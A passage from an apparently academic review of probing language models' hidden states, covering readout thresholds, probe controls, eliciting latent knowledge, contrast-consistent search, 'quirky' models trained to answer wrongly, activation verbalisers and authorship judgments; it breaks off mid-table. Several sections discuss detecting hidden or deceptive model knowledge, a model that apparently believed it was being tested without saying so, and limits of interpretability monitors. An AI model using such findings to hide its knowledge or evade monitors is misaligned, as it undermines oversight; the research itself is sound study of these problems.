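Information theory makes the distinction exact. Let Z be the right answer, R the final hidden state, S the scores and A the model's answer. The entropy H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows R and interprets it perfectly. The model computes S from R and A from S, and no computation can add information about Z, so

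H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | A)

In the counterexample, these three quantities are 0, 0 and 1 bit, so all the loss occurs between the scores and the answer. To show that the readout loses information, researchers must find a difference between the first two quantities. Comparing a probe with the model's answers measures neither of them.

The counterexample applies to earlier work by the same researchers, *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026). They gave models eight pairs of words, each linking a thing to a task, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asked for the task paired with one of the things. Fourteen models made enough errors to analyse. On those errors, a probe identified the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. When the researchers changed the hidden states to favour the task the probe had picked, accuracy rose in all eight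 models they tested, by 16.8 points on average.

This is good evidence that the later layers could use information about the right task, but it doesn't show where the unaltered models went wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues also found that the models' outputs were at least as sensitive to the relevant direction when the answer was wrong as when it was right, which counts against the explanation that the readout can't detect it.

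Ravulapalli and Chadha then tried to measure how much information is lost at the readout. They trained one decoder, a simple classifier, on Pythia 1.4B's final hidden states and another on its scores for the 25 possible tasks. On 193 errors the model made at the end of its training, the decoders had almost identical log loss, a penalty that grows as a decoder gives the right answer less probability. The decoder trained on the scores did better by 0.007 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.179 in favour of the scores to 0.162 in favour of the hidden states.

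The test could easily have missed a real difference. The decoder trained on states was right on 14.0% of the errors and the one trained on scores on 18.1%, while guessing among the six tasks in each prompt would give 16.7%. Neither had learned much from its 20 examples per task. The problem is clearer at an earlier stage of Pythia's training, where the decoder trained on scores did better by 1.81 nats. The scores can't contain more information than the state they come from, so that decoder must have done better because 25 scores are easier to learn from than a much longer hidden state.

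A test on short computer programs fits the same account. Six models had to track the value of a variable. When they got it wrong, a probe found the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would, but it never beat the model's own scores. The value the probe recovered was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the model.

### Where one threshold is not enough

No single threshold can explain a gap in how well two methods rank answers to the same question, such as the gap Gekhman and colleagues found. When their model had to verify answers about the Volvo B58 bus, it gave "BMW" a probability of .941 and "Volvo" .926, which are log-odds of 2.77 and 2.53 nats. Subtracting any constant from both leaves "BMW" ahead by 0.24 nats.

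Reversing the order would require subtracting at least 0.24 nats more from "BMW" than from "Volvo". This could be justified if the model's output prior makes it endorse familiar names too readily, but researchers would have to measure that prior for each name. They could then correct for it, as PMI does for phrases, and see how much of the probe's advantage remains. Villuri and colleagues claim that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence supports this for yes-or-no verdicts on logical conclusions, but they didn't test it on ranked answers.

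Multiple-choice questions fall in between, because a model can have a separate prior for each option letter. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes trained to predict the right answer are consistently more accurate than the models' own choices. Part of that gap may come from the models' letter preferences, which a method such as PriDe can remove without using the hidden states. Comparing the probes with the models' corrected choices would show how much the hidden states add.

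Moving the threshold also can't fix a reversed ranking. In another 30 configurations, Villuri and colleagues told the models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of .03, so it nearly always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%. The scores still contained almost all the information, since reversing them would give an AUC of .97, but the model had matched its verdict to the wrong letters. The three-way diagnosis doesn't cover this case, so evaluators should check for an AUC well below .5 before concluding that a verdict is absent.

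Some published gaps are hard to classify because the researchers compared accuracies instead of rankings. Ding and Zhang argue that their models encode causal directions but fail to express them. When they fitted a correction with a movable threshold to Qwen2.5 7B's Yes and No scores, a threshold of about −6.15 nats separated their calibration questions perfectly. If one threshold can do that, the scores already contain the answers to those questions, as we would expect from a threshold error. Ding and Zhang instead dismiss the result as an artefact of the fit. The test questions can't confirm a threshold error because the right answer to all of them was Yes, so any lower threshold would have helped.

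Moving the threshold works only if a model's scores vary enough. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) had language models verify records with yes-or-no judgments. A Qwen model gave graded scores, so a tuned threshold was practical. The scores from Gemma and Llama models were nearly all-or-nothing, so the researchers kept those models' own answers.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to today's leading models. The largest model Villuri and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters, and the two larger Qwen models already had well-placed thresholds on the standard prompt. The tests were synthetic, in English and limited to one-word answers. When the same researchers let models write their own conclusions, simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

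## How can an evaluator know that a probe reads the model's knowledge?

A probe can predict the right answer from a model's hidden states without reading what the model knows. It may instead have learned to solve the problem from its training labels, picked up a clue in the wording, or found information that plays no part in the model's answer. Researchers have controls for each possibility, but these controls rely on questions with trusted answers, which evaluators won't always have.

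### Training and testing a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher chooses a layer and a position in the text and records the hidden state h there for many labelled examples. The probe turns each state into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Logistic regression trains the probe by adjusting the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method sets w to the difference between the two classes' average states, which is how Bertolazzi and colleagues compute their validity direction.

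The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used to train it. The choice of layer needs the same care. Kazei (2026) notes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that trying 29 layers and reporting the best one gives a probe a small apparent advantage even when the hidden states contain nothing useful.

### Memorised labels

A hidden state in Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 numbers. A linear probe has a weight for each one, so it can fit almost any labelling of up to about 2,000 examples, including a random one. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the probe reads the model's knowledge. Kazei had only 784 questions and therefore reduced each state to 16 numbers before fitting a probe.

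Hewitt and Liang introduced a test for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 92% on the real task and 60% on the control is less accurate than one that scores 95% and 90%, but it gives better evidence about the hidden states because its selectivity is 32 points rather than 5.

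Holding out individual examples doesn't prevent memorisation if the test repeats answers or patterns from the training data. The probes of Llama 3's cipher answers, for example, fell to 0% on words they had not seen in training. Villuri and colleagues held out whole patterns of argument for this reason. Kazei did not hold out whole groups of similar questions, so near-duplicates may have appeared in both training and test data.

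### Clues in the wording

A text-only baseline is a classifier that is given the words but not the hidden states. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success isn't evidence of anything inside the model. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, a measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion had an AUC of .759, and a classifier using a separate, general-purpose text encoder had .642, compared with .964 for the probe of Qwen3-0.6B. The probe's AUC was at most .60 in the first few layers and reached .95 by layer 16, which suggests that the network computes the verdict instead of copying it from the wording.

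These baselines don't rule out every clue, since part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded.

If the baseline is a weak text classifier, it misses clues that the probe can use, which makes the probe look better than it is. A very strong classifier might solve the logic problem itself, and if the probe then matched it, the evaluator would learn little about whether the model had solved the problem too.

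### The probe's own threshold

A probe can also have a prior. If 90% of its training examples are true, logistic regression learns an offset that is about ln(.9/.1) = 2.2 nats more favourable to "true" than the one it would learn from balanced classes. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the probe will call too many of them true. Researchers can avoid this by balancing the training classes or subtracting the 2.2 nats. They can also report the AUC, which doesn't depend on the offset. Even balanced training doesn't guarantee a good threshold on new questions, as with the probe that ranked every Volvo answer correctly but scored all of them below .5.

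Unequal classes can also make a probe's accuracy look impressive. Kazei trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. There were 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals, so a probe that predicted "wrong answer" every time would be 73.2% accurate. The trained probe's balanced accuracy of .874 and AUC of .944 are better evidence than raw accuracy that it could tell the two apart.

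### When the visible answer is enough

Villuri and colleagues also audited the more common experiment, in which a model writes an answer freely and a probe predicts whether that answer is correct. They asked models to write the conclusion of an argument and compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

The result depended partly on how they marked the answers. When they matched keywords, the ten features had an AUC of .870 on new material and the probes .856. But longer answers tend to match more keywords, so anything that reflects length can help predict these marks. When two leading language models judged the answers instead, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these better labels, the visible features of Qwen3-4B's answers had an AUC of .947 and the probe only .818. Under a more lenient standard,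 the AUCs were .970 and .837. Adding the hidden states to the visible features didn't help.

The explanation is that the models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could see. Even before the answer began, four measures of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises, beat every probe. This kind of experiment therefore can't establish that the hidden states contained information about correctness, although they may have. Villuri and colleagues used one-word verdicts in their main test because a YES looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

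### Predicting errors before the answer begins

Kazei tested whether the hidden state just before the first word of an answer shows that the answer will be right. If a test contains only easy questions and questions about events after a model's training, a probe can predict errors by detecting a recent year. Kazei therefore added obscure facts that were probably in the training data but that the model was likely to get wrong. The comparison classifiers used the question's words, length, year and subject, and the one given the most information also used a hand-assigned category of expected difficulty.

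For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 points more accurate than the best of these classifiers on all 784 questions. It was 3.0 points more accurate on questions about earlier facts and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones. These differences are small enough to be noise.

The result does not hold for every model. The probe's advantage on two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, was as follows, in percentage points.

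| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Size doesn't explain Llama's lead, since Qwen3-4B is larger. Llama also refused many more questions, but its lead was still 20.8 and 17.7 points excluding refusals. Kazei suggests the cause may be a stage of Llama 3's training in which its developers taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

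Even a gain of 25 points doesn't show that the hidden state contains the answer. The hidden state may encode that a name is familiar without encoding the fact in question. That familiarity would help predict whether the model's answer is right, and a classifier given only the words of the question would often miss it.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

To test whether a probe reads the model's knowledge, researchers steer the model along the probe's direction. Kazei tried this with the refusal probe on 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly. Adding the direction, at 0.9 times the state's average length, raised the share of replies opening with typical refusal words, such as "As of", from 10% to 97%. Random directions of the same length had no such effect, so the size of the change to the state can't explain the increase.

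Only 30% of the altered replies became actual refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening words, without changing its hidden states, produced refusals about as often. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins rather than what the model knows. Pushing in the opposite direction turned 77% of one group of refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing a refusal seldom revealed a fact that the model knew but had not stated.

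The direction that predicted correct answers had no comparable effect. Pushing along it either way changed a few borderline answers but showed no sign of adding knowledge. A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it affects the output. Kazei fitted another refusal probe to the states just before the network's final rescaling step, and it separated refusals from wrong answers equally well but had about half the effect.

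### When nobody can supply the labels

All these tests assume that the evaluator knows the right answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers models that know things their evaluators can't check. Its example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. A predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, may produce an equally good video.

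To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal states. A probe is a simple kind of reporter.

People can label only the situations they understand, and at least two different reporters would fit those labels perfectly. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so they have the same training loss. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

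Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 2% of the training examples, a perfect direct translator disagrees with 2% of the labels, while a perfect human simulator agrees with all of them. Testing on held-out examples doesn't identify the simulator, because the same people label those examples.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the problem by using no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

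1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's hidden state for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state, to remove the difference between the two words.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

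The training minimises this loss, averaged over all questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. Giving both versions a probability of .5 would make it zero, so the second term penalises uncertainty. With p⁺ = .9 and p⁻ = .2, the loss is .01 + .04 = .05. With both at .5 it is 0 + .25 = .25, and with both at .9 it is .64 + .81 = 1.45.

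The probe's answer is Yes when the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above .5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so for each test set Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

They tested CCS on ten sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy across five models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 62.8% |
| Model's own answers with an adjusted threshold | 67.2% |
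| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

Adjusting the threshold so that the model gives each answer half the time recovers 4.4 of the 8.4 points by which CCS beat the original answers. About half of the apparent hidden knowledge was therefore available from the output scores.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% even with an adjusted threshold. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the probe had found knowledge that the prompt didn't change, though the evidence comes from a single model.

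### Other features fit the same rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't single out knowledge. Take any property h of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

L = [h − h]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

This is the lowest possible loss, and the probe's answer is h. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice.

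Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Without these words, CCS could tell positive reviews from negative ones. With them, its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs it identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's. They caution that the probe may only have detected whether the word Alice used matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

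Another test avoided that ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion on the final question. In the examples, Alice classified texts by topic but always gave the wrong topic for companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics well. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so adding more consistency rules may not separate the two.

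*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the subtraction step in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired states, the words "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be truth. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS agreed closely with a method that does not use consistency and finds the direction along which the pairs differ most.

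Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added a check for contradictions. They trained CCS probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", each followed by Yes or No. Their contradiction index is

CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

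If the probe gives these four versions .92, .11, .08 and .89, in order, the index is .17. If it gives the two Yes versions .85 and .88 and the two No versions .15 and .12, the index is .77, because the probe accepts both statements.

Some of the statement pairs differed only by the word "not". A control replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores of models whose hidden states had separated harmful from safe statements, which suggests that those scores depended on the meaning of "not" rather than just the presence of an extra word. But a representation of what people consider harmful would pass the same test, so the test can't show which statements the model represents as true.

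### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes where the right answer and the model's answer differ by design. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition problems was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained each of eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

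In the hardest test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. This imitates an evaluator who can check easy answers but must judge hard ones from a model that may be wrong. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor of .53 comes from probes trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling of .87 from probes trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, reached .79 and recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89% of the gap.

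Probes of the middle layers usually still gave the right answer in Bob's prompts, but some probes of later layers gave Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well on trusted examples as the best probe.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but just 15% when it used all the questions, as its designers intended. Its advantage was that it rarely switched to following Bob's answers.

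The researchers also tried to detect untruthful answers without working out the truth. They recorded the probe's scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts whose scores followed an unusual pattern. With the best probes, this method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of .95. The method worked less well where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it detected more than the name in the prompt.

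These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out a reporter that simulates someone's beliefs. The right answer was always the one Alice would give, so a probe could have succeeded by reading a representation of Alice's answer. The results also depended on the training method. The main experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69% in the seven models they compared.

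### Tools that put hidden states into words

A probe tests for one thing chosen in advance. Newer tools describe a hidden state in ordinary language, which can reveal things that nobody thought to test for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state into a text description. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the hidden state from that description. They train both copies together to make the predicted state as close as possible to the original.

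The verbaliser starts as a language model, so it has its own output prior. When several descriptions fit the state about equally well, it may output the most natural-sounding one. Suppose a hidden state represents that the user is a nurse but contains nothing about the user's sex. The verbaliser might still write "a female nurse", because the words often occur together. The training would correct this only if the extra word made the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

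The researchers checked the descriptions in several ways. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested but had not said so. The researchers looked for supporting evidence by using other interpretability methods and changing the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so the right diagnosis was known in advance. The agents did better with the tool than with the alternatives.

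These checks show that the descriptions contain real information, but they don't measure the verbaliser's prior. Researchers could estimate that prior by giving the verbaliser hidden states from unrelated text and counting how often it still produces the description of interest, much as contextual calibration uses a blank input.

Tools that translate a state into single words have a similar problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Part of the improvement comes from filtering out spurious words after the translation, but a filter can only remove words that researchers can recognise as spurious.

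Such tools are increasingly needed because a model's written reasoning may reveal less of how it reached an answer. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

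## Can an answer run opposite to what the model represents?

A model's scores can rank items in the wrong order, with an answer scoring higher when it is false than when it is true. Villuri and colleagues saw this when the letters A and B replaced YES and NO. Laubrock found it with ordinary answer words too, and studied how it is created or removed by post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations.

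### Why a threshold can't reverse the order

A shifted threshold changes every score by the same amount, so it can't change their order. If a model's AUC is reliably below .5, the evidence behind its answers must therefore tend to favour the wrong answer.

Accuracy below chance doesn't prove that a model's answers run opposite to what it represents. Suppose a model classifies texts as written by a person or an AI. Its evidence for "AI" has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for AI texts, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for human texts. With a threshold of −2, the model labels 89% of the AI texts "AI", but also 98% of the human ones. It therefore does worse than guessing, even though its evidence tends to be higher for AI texts (AUC = .59).

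An output prior could reverse the order only if it varied from text to text, such as by favouring "AI" when a text uses long words. But a preference that depends on the text is a kind of evidence, even if it is bad evidence.

### Who wrote this text?

Laubrock tested six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The clues to authorship are in the text itself, so a forgotten fact can't explain a wrong answer. There were three collections:

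- 300 chat messages, cut to 25 words each. Students wrote 61 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest.
- 103 segments of newspaper articles, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by AI.
- 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half from the books and half by ChatGPT.

The score for each text was the log-probability of "KI" (German for AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over two prompts that named the options in opposite orders. Laubrock calculated the AUC of these scores and converted it to d', which equals √2 × z(AUC).

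A negative d' means human texts tended to get higher scores for "AI" than AI texts did. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B, for example, had a d' of −0.81 on the chats. This corresponds to an AUC of .28, so a random AI message outscored a random human message only 28% of the time.

### Two lenses

Laubrock extended the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model to find where such judgments go wrong. In Brunswik's model, a judge can't observe a fact directly and must rely on cues. A judgment can fail because the cues are poor or because the judge uses good cues badly. For a language model, Laubrock split the judge's side into two lenses, encoding and readout. Encoding turns the cues in the text into hidden states, and readout turns the hidden states into an answer.

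The texts contained good cues to authorship, and the hidden states preserved them. Probes had a median d' of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. But a classifier that only counted words did at least as well, with a d' of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least .99 on the other two collections. The probe results therefore show that information about authorship was available in the hidden states, but not that the models had inferred who wrote the texts.

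The models made little use of this information in their answers. The table gives the d' of those answers before and after post-training, with the same prompt both times.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
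| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Many of the models also had a badly placed threshold. In 23 of these 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The negative values therefore describe the order of the scores, which mostly could not be seen in the answers.

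A model may put human and AI texts in the wrong order because it misjudges which features mark AI writing, rather than because it recognises AI texts and reports the opposite. Laubrock measured 34 properties of the chat messages and found that most post-trained models weighted them in the wrong direction. Gemma 3 12B, for example, treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although the human messages contained more of both. Laubrock suggests that the models may rely on an outdated stereotype of AI writing as stiff and formal. The useful cues also differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, the probes also put the messages in the wrong order. A model that relies on one fixed idea of AI writing could therefore classify news correctly but misjudge chats.

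The inversion may fade in larger models. In a pilot study, four commercial models rated their confidence that each chat message came from an AI. Across prompts, the AUC was .20 to .34 for GPT-5.4-mini but .69 to .90 for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Claude and GPT-5.4 labelled at most 14% of their own messages as AI. For Claude, at least, this looks more like a threshold set too high than a reversed ranking.

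### What post-training did to authorship judgments

Post-training lowered d' in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change across the six models was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. With two other wordings of the prompt included, the average change was −0.29, but d' fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The decline therefore holds on average, but a given model may not show it.

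A lower d' can also mean either that the scores carry less information about authorship or that the information they carry favours the wrong answer. Gemma 3 12B's scores for the textbook summaries lost information, with d' falling from 1.64 towards zero. Qwen3's scores for the newspaper segments gained information but favoured the wrong answer. Reversing them would have given an AUC of about .60 before post-training and .76 afterwards. Across the 18 comparisons, the average distance of d' from zero rose from 0.34 to 0.41 after post-training. Overall, the scores carried no less information about authorship, but more of it favoured the wrong answer.

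With 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chats, which suggests that the models had been relying on the wrong cues. But the examples didn't close the gap between base and post-trained models. Gemma 3 4B's base version reached a d' of 0.48 on the chats, while its post-trained version was still at −0.27.

### Negated statements

Outsiders cannot check the authorship results directly, because the students haven't been asked to consent to publication, the newspaper texts are confidential and the textbooks are under copyright. Laubrock therefore repeated the main analyses on public data. The models judged 748 pairs of negated statements, such as the true "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and the false "The city of Bokaro is not in India". Post-training mostly improved the answers on these pairs. The highest d' the test could measure was 4.54.

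| Model | d' of base model | d' after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models are hard to judge because they gave "True" and "False" only about a fifth to a third of their probability.

Probes of the base models separated true from false perfectly in all six cases. Laubrock concludes that these models represented the truth of the statements and that some of them read it out incorrectly. But the probes learned only from negated statements. A negated statement is true whenever the city isn't in the country named, so a probe could succeed by detecting mismatches even if the model ignored the word "not".

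In another of Laubrock's tests, probes trained on ordinary statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked negated statements in the wrong order in the base versions of OLMo 2 (−1.28) and Apertus (−1.43). After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly (0.69 and 3.05). Apertus may therefore have answered in the wrong order because it hadn't yet combined the fact with the negation, rather than because it computed the negated statement's truth value and then converted it into the wrong answer.

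Results were more mixed for hotel reviews, where the models had to tell genuine reviews from ones by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Probes reached a d' between 2.5 and 3.0, but the models' answers stayed between 0.00 and 0.86. Post-training lowered Gemma 3 4B's d' from 0.45 to 0.08 and raised Qwen3's from 0.06 to 0.50. In most models it also removed a tendency to judge positive reviews genuine more often than negative ones, but this didn't reliably improve their judgments.

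### How far should a stated base rate move an answer?

Laubrock also varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. Moving from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal observer's scores by

ln(.8/.2) − ln(.2/.8) = ln 16 = 2.77 nats

The base models' scores rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats. After post-training, five of the six models overshot, with increases of 3.67 to 10.93 nats, while OLMo 3 Think stayed near 1.2. Gemma 3 4B's increase also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 nats when the sentence named the human share first.

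Post-trained models give more extreme scores in general, so the overshoot doesn't prove that they give too much weight to base rates. If post-training tripled every log-odds, an ideal shift of 2.77 nats would become 8.3 without changing the balance between prior and evidence. The shift was 0.9 to 3.3 times the standard deviation of scores among texts of the same class in the base models, and 2.0 to 5.3 times in the post-trained ones. By this measure, base rates gained weight in most models, but much less than in the raw scores.

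A stated share should move the threshold without changing d'. However, the 95% interval for the change in d' excluded zero in 28 of 72 comparisons, where chance would produce about four. The changes averaged 0.14 in size and had no consistent direction. Constant sensitivity is therefore a reasonable approximation when averaging over many conditions, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d' between two prompts is weak evidence about a model. To limit the problem, Laubrock averaged over both orders of the options and compared versions of a model only on identical prompts.

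### Exchanging parts between versions of a model

Two versions of a model that started from the same weights are similar enough for researchers to exchange parts between them. In model stitching, researchers join the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other to find which layers carry a difference between the versions. In activation patching, they run both versions on the same prompt and replace one version's hidden states with the other's, at one layer and at chosen positions, to find where in the prompt the difference lies.

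Laubrock used both methods on OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose authorship judgments of the textbook summaries had changed during supervised fine-tuning. The lower layers decided the result, whereas the upper layers should have done so if fine-tuning had altered only the last step before the answer. With its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned model, Apertus had a d' of 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 for the fine-tuned one. The opposite combination had a d' of −0.50.

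Both of these hybrids fall outside the range of the two original models. Replacing only the base model's first layer with the fine-tuned model's first layer even raised d' to 0.73. Stitching evidently can produce effects of its own, so it is weak evidence about where the original models compute their judgments.

Patching gave a clearer result. The table shows Apertus's d' after an exchange at layer 16, halfway through the network.

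| Positions exchanged | Base model receiving fine-tuned states | Fine-tuned model receiving base states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| The text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| The question and answer cue after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network, the difference between the versions lay in the later positions, which take up information from the text, rather than in the text's own positions. But the later positions have already drawn on the text by that layer, so the result doesn't rule out changes at the text positions in earlier layers. When Laubrock repeated the exchange at other layers, the text positions carried 22% to 64% of the difference in much of the lower half of Apertus, but none at any layer of OLMo 2.

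For the negated statements, fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents the statement. Replacing the base model's layer 12 states at the statement's positions with those of the fine-tuned model transferred 82% of the improvement. All later layers were still the base model's, so its readout could already use the improved states. Most of the effect remained when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes negation regardless of the question. In Apertus, replacing the states at the statement's positions transferred at most 23% of the improvement.

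A direction that detects a concept may push a model's output away from that concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions that reliably separated texts with a concept from texts without it, but made the model express the concept less when added to its hidden states. They found such directions in three models and across five concepts. In 6 of Laubrock's 17 steering tests on the authorship judgments, pushing the hidden state towards "AI" similarly made the model more likely to answer "human". This adds little evidence beyond the inverted scores, because Laubrock steered at the position that produces the answer.

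### Two thousand labelled examples

Post-training may have repaired one judgment and damaged another because of what its data contained. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. The search used fixed patterns, so it could have missed some requests.

Laubrock tested the idea directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of these conversations, and in most conditions added 1,994 judgments of German news articles. These conditions used the same articles but differed in the question or the labels. The table gives the d' of the resulting models' authorship answers, averaged over three training runs.

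| Added judgments | New articles of the same kind | Newspaper | Textbooks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
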